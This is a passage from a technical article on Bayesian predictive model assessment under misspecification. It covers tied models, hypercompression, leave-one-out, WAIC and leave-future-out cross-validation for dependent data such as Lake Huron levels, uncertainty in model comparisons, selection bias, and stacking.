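The average loss therefore increases towards L0 as data accumulate. The two-point model predicts best with no data, when its forecast is the equal mixture given by the prior.

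Nagayasu and Watanabe attribute the lower loss to the posterior being able to concentrate on whichever best distribution is nearer to the data. That explains the marginal likelihood, which measures fit to the observed data, but not G. In the two-point model, the loss is exactly L0 when the posterior has concentrated on either distribution, so the whole reduction comes from samples with S near zero, where the forecast is still a mixture.

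Their example is closer to practice. The true curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls again, symmetrically around x = 0. The model is a single sigmoid unit, 1/(1 + e^(−(ax + b))), which can follow the rise on the left or the fall on the right equally well, but not both. The best parameter values are therefore a = ±5.13, both with b = 7.71. They simulated samples of 100 to 600 observations, with at least 10,000 data sets at each size. The average log marginal likelihood followed their formula up to a roughly constant difference, as the theory predicts. They did not test WAIC, and they leave its large-sample behaviour when parameter values tie for best to future work.

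### Forecasts that beat every member of the model

A Bayesian forecast can have a lower loss than L0 because it is a mixture, and a mixture of the model's distributions may not belong to the model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, call a large gain of this kind hypercompression. It cannot occur if the model is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its distributions. Few practical models are convex. To be convex, a linear regression with normal errors would have to allow errors that follow any mixture of normal distributions.

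They show that hypercompression can also occur when the best distribution is unique. In their simulations, half of the observations have all covariates and the outcome equal to exactly 0. For the rest, the covariates vary and the outcome is noise around 0. The model assumes the same noise variance for every observation, so its best distribution has mean 0 everywhere and half the variance of the noisy points.

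Bayesian averaging over regressions with up to 50 covariates favored complicated curves instead. Their forecasts had a very small variance at the repeated point, and the low log loss there more than offset poor forecasts elsewhere. On one simulated data set, forecasting each observation from the earlier ones gave a lower total log loss than the best single distribution until about the hundredth observation. At about the ninetieth, the gap was so large that its probability under the model and prior was below e^(−30). Over this range, the average squared error of the forecasts was about three times that of the flat line.

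When Grünwald and van Ommen replaced model averaging with a single 50-covariate regression, the posterior eventually settled near the best distribution, though slowly. That model is regular, so the finite-variance condition holds and the problem is sample size. At the smaller sizes, a low LOO or WAIC could be a fair estimate of the log loss but a poor guide to the fitted curve. They also used LOO to choose an exponent below 1 for the likelihood, which makes the posterior learn more slowly. This worked well when they scored LOO by squared error and very badly when they scored it by log loss. They consider the ordinary posterior fine for anyone who wants only a low log loss.

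They also describe a sign of trouble that a single fit can miss. For each observation in turn, they take the average log loss of the distributions in the current posterior and subtract the log loss of their mixture. The difference is large when the posterior spreads over distributions that disagree. In the two-point model the difference is usually almost zero at any given n, but S is a random walk that keeps returning to zero, and each return adds to the sum of the differences. This sum averages 7.3 over 100 observations and grows like √n. If the data came from one of the two distributions, its average would stay below 2 however long the sequence.

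### How common ties are

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) states that the condition "is not satisfied in general" when the truth is outside the model and singular for it, whereas *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) describes the conditions of the theory as "considered to be fulfilled in most situations". Both statements can be true if most users' models are regular or nearly contain the truth.

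Exact ties between different distributions should be rare, because a small change in the true process breaks them unless a symmetry preserves them, as in the sigmoid example. The symmetries of a neural network do not usually cause this problem, because exchanging two hidden units changes the parameters but not the forecast.

Near-ties matter more than exact ties, because a finite sample may be too small to distinguish the two. Suppose two distributions differ in loss by δ, and the log ratio of their densities has standard deviation s. Over n observations, the better distribution's total advantage in log density has mean nδ and standard deviation s√n, so the sample separates them reliably only when n is several times (s/δ)². If the mean of the data in the two-point model is 0.05 instead of 0, (s/δ)² is 400. N(1, 1) is then the unique best distribution and the condition holds, but with c at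 about 0.025 instead of ½. Theorems for large n therefore give little information about samples of 100 from this process.

In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) compare two wrong models of a fair coin, in which the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. The posterior probability of the first model lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27% of data sets of 1,000 tosses, but in only 0.9% of data sets of a million tosses. Changing 0.4 to 0.42 makes the first model slightly better than the second, yet with 1,000 tosses the second still has a posterior probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets. This happens in more than 1% of data sets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611.

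Ties also arise between models with free parameters. In one of their examples, the truth is N(0, 1), and both models estimate the mean but fix the variance, at 4 in one and about 0.39 in the other. The two models are equally wrong, and each model's posterior probability again goes to 0 or 1 as n grows. Reducing the variance of 4 to 3.3 makes that model better, but the worse model still has a posterior probability above 0.99 in 5% of data sets of 100 observations.

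Yang and Zhu's practical case is reconstructing evolutionary trees from genetic sequences. Each tree is a discrete choice, the model of sequence change is always a simplification, and the data sets are large. Biologists so often obtain a probability of 100% for a group of species that they commonly report only the lower values. Different analyses of the same species can give near-certain support to conflicting trees. Yang and Zhu suggest that near-ties between wrong models may be a major cause.

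*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* reports a similar pattern in model comparison more generally.

The posterior over a set of models often concentrates on one of them even though other measures of fit show no strong preference. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) adds that a moderate change in the data can shift the posterior to another model. Near-ties therefore pose the greatest risk to analysts who average over several models in one posterior. A single regression with continuous coefficients and a single-peaked posterior is much less likely to have the problem.

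## The level of Lake Huron: when the observations depend on each other

The tied models of the last case were fitted to independent observations, as were almost all the models before them. Independence is an assumption about the true process, and it can be wrong, just as an assumed mean or variance can. Yearly lake levels, for example, are dependent, because a high level one year makes a high level more likely the next.

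*Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) studies the level of Lake Huron in feet for the 98 years from 1875 to 1972. The levels are strongly correlated from year to year and drift down somewhat. The forecasting model is an autoregression of order 4, which predicts each level from the previous four, with normal noise.

Several arguments for the estimators fail when observations depend on each other. LOO and hold-out are unbiased only if the scored observations are equivalent to new data, but here the years next to a left-out year stay in the training data. The theorems about WAIC assume independent draws from q, and even de Finetti's argument for q fails, because the order of the years matters.

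Dependence also makes it unclear what a new observation is. Liu and Rue (2022) point out in *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* that the prediction task has no unique definition when the draws aren't independent. For the lake, the target could be next year's level, the level ten years later or a value missing from the middle of the record. Large n is ambiguous too, because a series can grow by covering more years or by having more measurements in the same years.

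### A model that ignores the order of the years

Suppose each year's level has a normal distribution with variance 1, and levels k years apart have correlation 0.9^k. An analyst ignores the order of 98 yearly levels and fits them with a normal model that has variance 1, an unknown mean and a flat prior on that mean. The model has the correct distribution for any single level, and its only false assumption is that the levels are independent.

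| Average loss minus L0, n = 98 | Independent years | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss T | −0.005 | −0.087 |
| WAIC | 0.005 | −0.078 |
| LOO | 0.005 | −0.078 |
| True loss for next year | 0.005 | −0.004 |
| True loss for a year in the distant future | 0.005 | 0.087 |

Correlated errors average out slowly, so the variance of the sample mean is 0.175 instead of 0.010. The training loss is therefore 0.173 below the loss for a distant year, which corresponds to 17 effective parameters. WAIC's effective number of parameters is 0.8, because its penalty adds up the posterior variance of each year's log-likelihood and leaves out the covariances between years. Takeuchi's matrix I has the same defect when it includes only the variance of a single year's gradient.

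WAIC and LOO agree to four decimal places here, but both are far too low. The error would not hide the model's main fault, which is that it ignores the correlation between years. An autoregression given that correlation would forecast next year with a loss about 0.83 lower.

### Filling a gap and forecasting

Now take the autoregression of order 1 that generates these levels,

y_t = φ y_{t−1} + e_t

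where the e_t are independent normal errors with variance s². If φ and s² are known, next year's level has a forecast variance of s².

LOO removes a year from the middle of the series and predicts it from all the others. The density of the whole series contains y_t in only two factors, one for the step into year t and one for the step out of it:

exp(−(y_t − φy_{t−1})²/(2s²)) × exp(−(y_{t+1} − φy_t)²/(2s²))

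Collecting the terms in y_t² gives (1 + φ²)/(2s²), so y_t has variance s²/(1 + φ²) given its two neighbours, and more distant years don't change this variance. With φ = 0.9, it is s²/(1 + 0.81) = 0.55s². Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2018) give the general rule for normal models, including spatial ones, in *Efficient leave-one-out cross-validation for Bayesian non-factorized … models*. The variance of one value given all the others is 1 divided by the corresponding diagonal element of the inverse covariance matrix.

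| Prediction with φ = 0.9 known | Variance, in units of s² | Average loss minus that of a one-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A missing year, both neighbours known | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| The middle of a three-year gap | 1.09 | 0.04 |
| The middle of a five-year gap | 1.61 | 0.24 |
| One year ahead | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two years ahead | 1.81 | 0.30 |
| Four years ahead | 3.00 | 0.55 |

LOO in this sense underestimates the one-year forecast loss by 0.30 per year, even though the model and its parameters are exactly right. A longer series does not reduce the error.

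### Leave-future-out validation on the lake

Leave-future-out validation scores each year with a model fitted only to earlier years. Bürkner and colleagues required at least 20 years of history, which leaves 78 forecasts, for 1895 to 1972. The exact version needs a new fit for every forecast. Their approximation works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the first 20 years and forecast year 21.
2. Move forward one year at a time. Instead of refitting, weight each posterior draw by the density it gives to the years observed since the last fit, and smooth the weights as in PSIS.
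3. Refit to all the years so far when Pareto k, the diagnostic for unreliable weights, exceeds 0.7, and continue from there.

The table gives their elpd totals for one-year forecasts, with those of a later rerun in the Stan documentation. Higher is better.

| | Original paper | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-future-out | −93.48 | −92.31 |
| Approximate leave-future-out | −93.62 | −92.44 |
| PSIS-LOO on the same 78 years | −88.9 | −88.7 |

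The paper reports three refits, while the rerun needed two fits, including the first. The approximation is less accurate for forecasts of four years at a time, with errors of 1.4 in the paper and 3.6 in the rerun. Moving backwards from the full data also works, but it takes more refits because the draws come from a posterior narrower than the one they have to represent.

In the paper, LOO gives a better score than exact leave-future-out by 4.6, or 0.06 per forecast. This is much less than the 0.30 for filling a gap, because the software computes a different LOO. Each of its terms is the density of one year's level given the earlier levels. Removing a term from the posterior leaves that year's level in place as an input for the following years. The software's LOO therefore forecasts one year ahead, but with parameters learned partly from later years.

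The d/(2n) rule for excess loss gives a rough idea of how much that matters. The model has six parameters: four coefficients, a mean and a noise standard deviation. By this rule, the excess loss averages about 0.062 per forecast with histories of 20 to 97 years, against 0.031 when every fit uses 97 years. The extra 0.031 explains about half of the difference. The rule is crude for a history of 20 years, and the downward drift, which the model has no term for, may account for some of the rest.

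Which figure is better depends on the target. For a forecast of 1973 from all 98 years, the rule gives an excess loss of 0.031, so the software's LOO could be closer if the lake keeps behaving as it did and the four lags capture the dependence. Leave-future-out is then too pessimistic, because many of its forecasts come from short histories. If the level drifts, LOO is too optimistic, because it uses later levels to estimate the mean for earlier years.

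Bürkner and colleagues also simulated series of 200 observations from six models, with and without trends and autoregression. Their approximation was accurate throughout and needed refits at no more than 3% of the observations. LOO was too optimistic for every model except the constant one, especially for those with a trend. They always fitted the model that had generated the data, so the simulations do not test misspecification.

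### Holding out the last years

The simplest alternative is hold-out validation, which fits the model to the first 49 years and scores it on the last 49. The excess loss from learning six parameters is then about 0.061, nearly the same as the leave-future-out average. But hold-out scores only 49 forecasts, while leave-future-out scores 78. If the model is right, the loss of a one-year forecast has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the standard error of the average is 0.10 for hold-out and 0.08 for leave-future-out.

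The estimate of the average loss is less precise if the model has to forecast the whole second half without seeing any of it, because errors in neighbouring years are then strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the 49 years give about as much information as six independent years. A single split also tests the model on only one stretch of history, which may be unusual.

Standard errors for leave-future-out are not well developed. Bürkner and colleagues suggest using the usual LOO formula for one-year forecasts, and using every M-th value for M-year forecasts. According to its documentation, the standard error from the R function *lfo* is a crude approximation that ignores possible serial correlation. When the model has the wrong lags, its forecast errors are usually correlated, so a standard error that ignores the correlation can be too small.

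### Two wrong autoregressions

In *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023) compared two wrong models of a process with two lags and two covariates. Both models had only one lag. Model A included only the first covariate and model B included neither, so A was closer to the truth. The researchers varied the strength of the dependence from none to very strong, with 100 observations per series.

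The main difference was between pointwise and joint scoring. A pointwise score adds up the log densities of single years, while a joint score uses one density for a block of consecutive years. If the levels in two neighbouring years have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the pairs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same pointwise score, but the joint log density of the second pair is 9.5 lower, because a jump of that size is very unlikely.

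When the covariate's effect was small, both kinds of score worked about equally well on independent data. As the dependence grew, joint scores changed little, but pointwise cross-validation chose the worse model increasingly often, and almost always at the strongest dependence. The true pointwise score, which scores each year of a new series without using that series' earlier levels, also favoured model B in most samples, so estimation error was not the main cause. A likely reason is that a small effect is easy to see against the noise from one year to the next but not against the much larger variation of a persistent series. With a larger effect, cross-validation chose correctly except when the dependence was very strong.

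Cooper and colleagues also compared ways of splitting the series. In h-block validation, the analyst omits h years on each side of the test year from the training data. In hv-block validation, the analyst does the same around a test block of 2v + 1 years. Making either h or v too large led to more wrong model choices, because it left less data for fitting. Leave-future-out also left less data for fitting, and so chose the wrong model substantially more often than schemes that also trained on later years.

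These results concern the choice between models. Cooper and colleagues do not claim that schemes that use later data give nearly unbiased estimates of the loss. They suggest LOO as a first pass when the dependence is weak, and joint scoring when the dependence is strong or the LOO result is unclear. Joint scoring usually requires refitting the model, because the importance weights for a whole block tend to have very heavy tails.

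### Leaving out groups

In leave-group-out validation, the analyst chooses a group Iᵢ for each observation i, containing i and any other observations that would make the prediction too easy, and averages −log p(yᵢ | y without Iᵢ). A group can be a stretch of years, all the sites near a point on a map, or all the measurements of one unit, as in the schools example.

In models that combine several kinds of dependence, it is often unclear which observations to leave out together. Liu and Rue therefore use the fitted model to choose them. To predict observation i, they leave out the observations whose linear predictors (the model's underlying values before noise) correlate most strongly with that of i. The user sets one number, which controls how hard the prediction is. In a simple time series, this method leaves out a stretch of years around the test year. In the autoregression with φ = 0.9,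 the middle year of a three-year gap is about as hard to predict as next year, but this need not hold in general.

*Automatic cross-validation in structured models* (2023) describes software that builds the groups and computes the scores for relatively large data sets in a few seconds, without refitting. It can also use one model's groups to score other models. Analysts should do this when comparing models, since otherwise each model is scored on a different prediction task. A wrong model may also have the wrong correlations and so produce unsuitable groups. *Joint leave-group-out cross-validation in Bayesian spatial models* (2025) applies joint scoring to spatial data.

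Ordinary LOO is still useful for models with a hidden series behind the observations. According to a thread on the Stan forum, *Leave-future-out cross-validation for time-series models*, it is valid for assessing how the observations vary around the hidden series, while forecasts test the model of the series itself.

### WAIC for dependent data

Watanabe states that LOO and WAIC are asymptotically equivalent if the sample is independent or exchangeable, but not otherwise. He adds that evaluation methods for time series and other dependent data are not yet fully developed.

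In the autoregression, WAIC is no longer equivalent to LOO that fills gaps by predicting each year from the years before and after it. Software normally computes WAIC from the density of each year given the earlier ones, so with a long series and a correct model it estimates the one-year forecast loss. Gap-filling LOO stays 0.30 below that loss at φ = 0.9. The software's version of LOO uses the same terms as WAIC, and those two should still agree, because the cumulant argument does not require independent observations.

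Kadhem (2026), in *On WAIC for Dependent Data*, finds this agreement in hidden Markov models, where an unobserved state switches between a few values over time. When the true model had two states, the averages of WAIC and LOO differed by at most 0.04 on the scale with the factor of −2. WAIC chose the right number of states in 40% of data sets and LOO in 37%. Kadhem proposes replacing the WAIC penalty with the posterior variance of the total log-likelihood, which includes the covariances between years, and this version chose correctly in 93%. The paper gives the number of data sets as 100, but all its percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30. The simulations measure recovery of the true model, not predictive loss, and a criterion with a heavier penalty does well when the smallest candidate is the right one. With three true states, though, the new version still chose correctly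 in 87% of data sets, against 40% for both WAIC and LOO.

Kadhem's claim that the new criterion equals WAIC for independent observations is wrong. In the normal model with variance 1, the gradients cancel when summed, as they did for DIC, so the new penalty is exactly ½ for any data. WAIC's penalty is about 1 when the model is correct.

For the 98 correlated levels, the penalty would have to be about 17 to estimate the loss for a distant year, but the new penalty is still ½. Kadhem also offers a version that saves computation by including only covariances between nearby years. With a limit of three years, its penalty for the lake averages 4.6, which is better than the full formula's ½ but about a quarter of what is needed.

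## Choosing one of several wrong models: when the difference between the estimators matters

Kadhem judged criteria by the models they select, and most analysts estimate predictive loss to choose a model. Subtracting one model's estimated loss from another's cancels some errors but not others, so the difference has different errors from a single estimate. The sizes of these errors are easiest to see with independent observations.

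### The parts of an estimated difference

Suppose an analyst fits models A and B to the same n observations and subtracts one LOO estimate from the other. Under Watanabe's theorems, each estimate is the sum of L̂0, which is the loss on the observed data of the model's best density, and a term of order 1/n for learning the parameters. Software usually sums the loss over the observations instead of averaging it, so the table gives the sizes on both scales.

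| Part of the estimated difference | Average per observation | Sum over n observations |
|---|---|---|
| True difference in L0 | constant | grows like n |
| Sampling noise in the difference of L̂0 | n^(−1/2) | grows like √n |
| Cost of learning the parameters, and error in estimating it | 1/n | constant |
| Gap between WAIC and LOO | at most n⁻² | at most 1/n |

The noise in the second row comes from the log ratio of the two best densities, which varies across observations. If the log ratio has standard deviation s, its sum over n observations has standard deviation s√n. WAIC and LOO contain the same L̂0, so they share this noise.

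With n = 100 and s = 0.5, the summed difference has a standard error of 5. In a linear regression with known noise variance and equal leverages, the formula for the gap between LOO and WAIC gives an average of 0.012 over the whole data set with five coefficients, and about 0.09 with ten. Some of this gap cancels when one model's estimate is subtracted from the other's. If A's true lead is 5, B appears to be ahead in about 16% of data sets, and switching from WAIC to LOO would rarely change which model appears to be ahead. With 400 observations, the lead is 20, the standard error is 10, and B appears to be ahead in about 2% of data sets.

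The gap between WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation can change which model is chosen when an influential observation affects one model much more than the other, as when regressions with normal and Student-t errors are compared on the stack loss data. The gap is far larger if software scores one model conditionally and the other marginally, as with the roach counts. Hold-out validation is also noisier than both, since scoring only 50 of the 100 observations raises the standard error of the average difference between models from 0.05 to 0.07.

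Computational errors do not cancel when models are compared, because each model has its own posterior draws. Vehtari and Bockting add that the loo package calculates the Monte Carlo error of a total as if the errors in its terms were independent. All the terms come from the same draws, so their errors tend to be positively correlated, and the reported Monte Carlo error is too small.

### The standard error of a difference

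For each observation, let dᵢ be the log density that A gives to yᵢ after a fit without it, minus the log density that B gives. A's estimated lead is the sum of the dᵢ, and its standard error is

SE = √[ n/(n − 1) × Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² ]

where d̄ is the average of the dᵢ. This works like a paired test, since an observation that both models predict badly adds little to the spread of the differences.

For the four waiting times, the variance-4 model's leads over the variance-1 model are 1.31, −0.69, −0.19 and 3.81. They sum to 4.23, with a standard error of 4.04. But over repeated samples of four from the exponential distribution, the summed lead has a standard deviation of 8.8. Most samples of four contain no very long wait, so they underestimate the spread.

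Statisticians usually then treat the error as normal with this standard deviation, and have done so since at least the 1980s. Vehtari (2020), in *more limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations*, remarks that there has been surprisingly little theoretical analysis of whether this approximation is valid.

### When the standard error misleads

In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson, Matamoros and Vehtari simulated outcomes that depend on one covariate with an effect of 1 and a second whose effect they varied from zero upwards. They compared a model that includes the second covariate with one that leaves it out. For each setting, they generated 2,000 data sets, with 16 to 1,024 observations per data set, and used 4,000 further data sets to compute the true difference in predictive performance between the models.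 In some runs, they moved one observation 20 standard deviations from its mean.

The estimated standard error was unreliable when the models made similar predictions, when the data contained outliers that the models did not allow for, or when there were few observations, say under 100. Resampling the dᵢ with random weights (the Bayesian bootstrap) was no better than the normal approximation.

The earlier comparison of a fixed mean with an estimated one shows what goes wrong when models make similar predictions. The data are standard normal, model A fixes the mean at 0 and model B estimates it, both with the correct variance of 1. Let z be the sample mean divided by its standard error, 1/√n. To leading order, LOO estimates A's lead as 1 − z²/2, while A's true lead for these particular fits is z²/2. The reported standard error of the estimated lead is about |z|.

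| n = 100 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO's estimate of A's lead | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Reported standard error | 0.07 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| True lead | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In the first column, A appears to be ahead by 14 standard errors, although the two forecasts are practically identical. In the last column, B appears to be ahead but predicts worse. The error of the estimate is 1 − z², which has a standard deviation of 1.41 and a skewness of −2.8 at every sample size. Sivula and colleagues prove the same limiting skewness for a regression with one useless covariate. The reported standard error is below 1.41 in 84% of samples, and its median is 0.67, about half the correct value.

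This failure does little harm to prediction, because the forecasts are nearly the same whichever model the analyst picks. To learn whether the extra covariate matters, it is better to look at the posterior distribution of its coefficient.

Outliers bias the estimated difference itself. Suppose 99 of 100 observations have mean 0 and mean square 1, and the other is at 20. The outlier moves B's estimated mean to 0.2, and the LOO estimate has A ahead by 1.0. If future data contain no outliers, A's true lead is 2.0. If every future set of 100 contains one observation near 20, B is ahead by 4.0, because its estimated mean has moved towards a value that will recur. In the simulations, the estimated difference could also be too large, too small or of the wrong sign. Sivula and colleagues therefore advise checking and improving the models before comparing them.

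Vehtari (2025), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*, analyzes real data, assuming that every model is too simple. One data set has the reaction times of 18 people limited to three hours of sleep a night for a week. Both models give each person a separate baseline, and the larger one adds a separate trend for each person. With normal errors, the larger model leads by 13, with a standard error of 9.8, and two observations are clear outliers. With Student-t errors, it leads by 45, with a standard error of 8.6. The wrong error distribution in both models had hidden most of the difference between them. Changing it improved the larger model by 41.

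Another of Vehtari's examples regresses the energy content of milk on brain composition and body mass in 17 primate species. The regression leads a model with no covariates by 4.0, with a standard error of 2.4, and the normal approximation gives a probability of 0.95 that it predicts better. Because the sample is so small, he doubles the standard error as a precaution, which lowers the probability to about 0.8. The posterior intervals for both coefficients exclude zero, so the parameters give clearer evidence than the predictive comparison does.

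### Picking the best of many models

When an analyst picks the model with the best estimate, that estimate becomes optimistic, even if the estimate for each model is unbiased. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, call this selection-induced bias and distinguish it from overfitting in selection, which is the loss from choosing a worse model.

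In one experiment, K candidate models were fitted to 100 observations. The baseline had only an intercept, and each of the others added one covariate. Only one of these covariates could have a real effect. The bias from selecting a model was negligible with two candidates but not with 100 candidates, unless the real effect was above about 0.3 (the outcome had a variance of 1).

The formulas behind the last table explain the pattern when no covariate has an effect. Each covariate has its own z, and LOO estimates its gain over the baseline as z²/2 − 1. The largest of 99 independent values of z² averages about 7.7, so the best-looking covariate appears to gain about 2.8. In fact, including it worsens the forecasts by z²/2, or about 3.8. The covariate that looks most useful predicts worst because it fits the noise most closely. Selection mainly distorts the estimate, since the forecasts lose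 only 0.04 per observation. McLatchie and Vehtari also describe the overfitting in their simulation as negligible.

Their remedy treats the K estimated differences as draws from a normal distribution around zero. It estimates the spread σ from the upper half of the differences, and then takes the expected size of the largest one:

Φ⁻¹((K − ½)/K) × σ

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. The multiplier is 0.67 for two models, 1.64 for ten and 2.58 for a hundred. If the best lead over the baseline is below this threshold, they treat all the candidates as equivalent. The threshold matched the average best lead closely in simulations without any real effects.

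The problem is worse when an analyst adds covariates one at a time and picks the best at every step. For this procedure, McLatchie and Vehtari correct any apparent gain below the threshold by subtracting 1.5 times the threshold. They base the factor on the negative correlation between LOO and the true loss in Watanabe's neural network experiment, and acknowledge that one example is weak evidence. The correction was slightly too small when there were as many covariates as observations. They suggest that the bias becomes negligible with more than about four observations per covariate.

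When there are many candidate models, Piironen and Vehtari prefer, where possible, to build one large model with careful priors, check it, and then look for smaller models whose forecasts stay close to its forecasts. Comparing the smaller models' forecasts with those of the large model avoids much of the noise in the observations. They report in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) that maximising a cross-validation score tends to find overfitted models.

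When comparing two models, McLatchie and Vehtari keep Vehtari's rule that a difference below 4 is small. With a standard error of 2, a lead of 4 corresponds to a 98% probability that the leading model is better. For a smaller lead, they suggest combining the models, keeping both, or choosing the more complex one if its priors are reasonable.

### A dispute about true models

Bayesian statisticians call a comparison M-closed if one of the candidate models is the true process, though nobody knows which, and M-open if none of them is. Much of the criticism of LOO concerns M-closed comparisons.

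Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, ask what happens when a simple law is true and every observation agrees with it. Their first example is a law such as "all ravens are black". The simple model gives every raven a probability of 1 of being black. The complex model leaves this probability θ unknown, with a Beta(a, b) prior, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1). After n black ravens, the simple model's lead under LOO is

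−n log[(a + n − 1)/(a + n − 1 + b)]

which approaches b as n grows. To turn a lead into a weight, Gronau and Wagenmakers use e^lead/(1 + e^lead). With a uniform prior b is 1, and the weight of the true law never rises above 0.731. With a = b = ½, the lead falls from 0.69 after one raven to 0.51 after ten, so further confirmation weakens the support. They want the support for a true law to rise with every confirmation and to grow without limit. The Bayes factor, the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods, does this. With a uniform prior it equals n + 1.

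As n grows, the complex model's estimate of θ approaches 1 and its disadvantage per raven shrinks like 1/n, so the lead summed over n ravens stays bounded.

In the second example the law gives a probability of ½, and the data contain equal numbers of successes and failures. By the same algebra, the simple model's lead tends to 1 for every Beta prior. This is the z = 0 column of the table above, where the data favour the simple model most. With random data from a fair coin, the lead is 1 − z²/2 in large samples, so the simple model's weight averages 0.62 and falls below ½ in 16% of samples. Vehtari had guessed in *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* that random data would bring the weights closer to ½.

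Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, reply that real comparisons are almost always M-open, the case cross-validation is meant for. They also object that the weights ignore the standard error. When a model leads by 5 with a standard error of 5, the formula gives it a weight of 0.993, but the normal approximation gives a probability of only 0.84. They add that when one model contains the other, the two end up making the same predictions. An analyst who reports the complex model with θ close to ½ loses little, and Vehtari and colleagues usually prefer that model because it does not understate the uncertainty.

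Vehtari and colleagues concede that LOO is poor at detecting small differences. Suppose the true mean is ε, the simple model fixes it at 0, and the complex model estimates it. The complex model's lead is about nε²/2, with a standard error of ε√n, so it reaches two standard errors at n = 16/ε². The posterior mean of the parameter is two posterior standard deviations from zero at n = 4/ε², a quarter of the data. They describe this loss of precision as a consequence of not trusting any model to describe future data.

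Gronau and Wagenmakers maintain in a rejoinder that methods based on LOO do not suit the aims of mathematical psychology. The disagreement is partly about purpose, since a researcher who wants to establish that an effect is exactly zero needs support for the simple model to grow as the data accumulate, while someone who wants good forecasts does not.

### When every candidate is wrong

If the candidates have different values of L0, the problem that Gronau and Wagenmakers describe disappears. As the sample grows, the better model's lead becomes large relative to the noise, so LOO, WAIC and hold-out all eventually select it. A Bayes factor usually does too, but the model it selects can still be far from the truth.

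The problem persists if two wrong models contain the same best distribution. Suppose the true variance is 4, while models A and B both assume a variance of 1. The best density in both models is then a standard normal. LOO estimates A's lead as 2.5 − 2z², so it selects B whenever z² exceeds 1.25. This happens in 26% of samples, compared with 16% when the assumed variance is right, and more data do not reduce either figure. In the samples where LOO selects B, A's true lead averages 4.1 for the whole data set, which is 0.04 per observation with n = 100 and 0.0004 with n = 10,000. The wrong choice is therefore common but adds little predictive loss per observation, so it matters little unless the analyst cares about the extra parameter for its own sake. Using WAIC leads to practically the same choices.

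Two wrong models with equal expected losses but different best distributions are a harder case, as with N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) when the data are standard normal. The estimated difference in their total losses is then pure noise. Its typical size grows in proportion to √n, it can have either sign, and its standard error is about right. Since neither model predicts better, it is best not to choose between them.

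### Stacking

Stacking forecasts with a weighted average of the models' predictive densities. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the method selects those that maximise the LOO score of the combined forecast:

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

where pₖ(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) is model k's forecast density for observation i after a fit to the others. The calculation needs only the densities that LOO already produces. Its weights depend on how the forecasts complement each other at each observation, whereas weights based on total scores use one number per model.

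For the two tied distributions, the best weights are ½ and ½. With 100 observations, the estimated weight of either has a standard deviation of about 0.08, which raises the average loss by only 0.005. Stacking therefore keeps nearly all of the equal mixture's gain of 0.37, whereas the ordinary posterior gains 0.04 on average. According to Vehtari and colleagues, stacking also did better than averaging by posterior probability, or by weights from total LOO scores, in several M-open examples that Yuling Yao and colleagues published in 2018.

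Stacking weights are not probabilities that a model is true, and a model can get a small weight merely because another makes similar forecasts. The weights also rely on the observed data to represent future data. In the raven example, stacking gives the simple law that all ravens are black a weight of 1, whatever the prior and the sample size. Vehtari would not trust that weight. The law gives a white raven probability zero, so observing a single one would give the stacked forecast an infinite loss.
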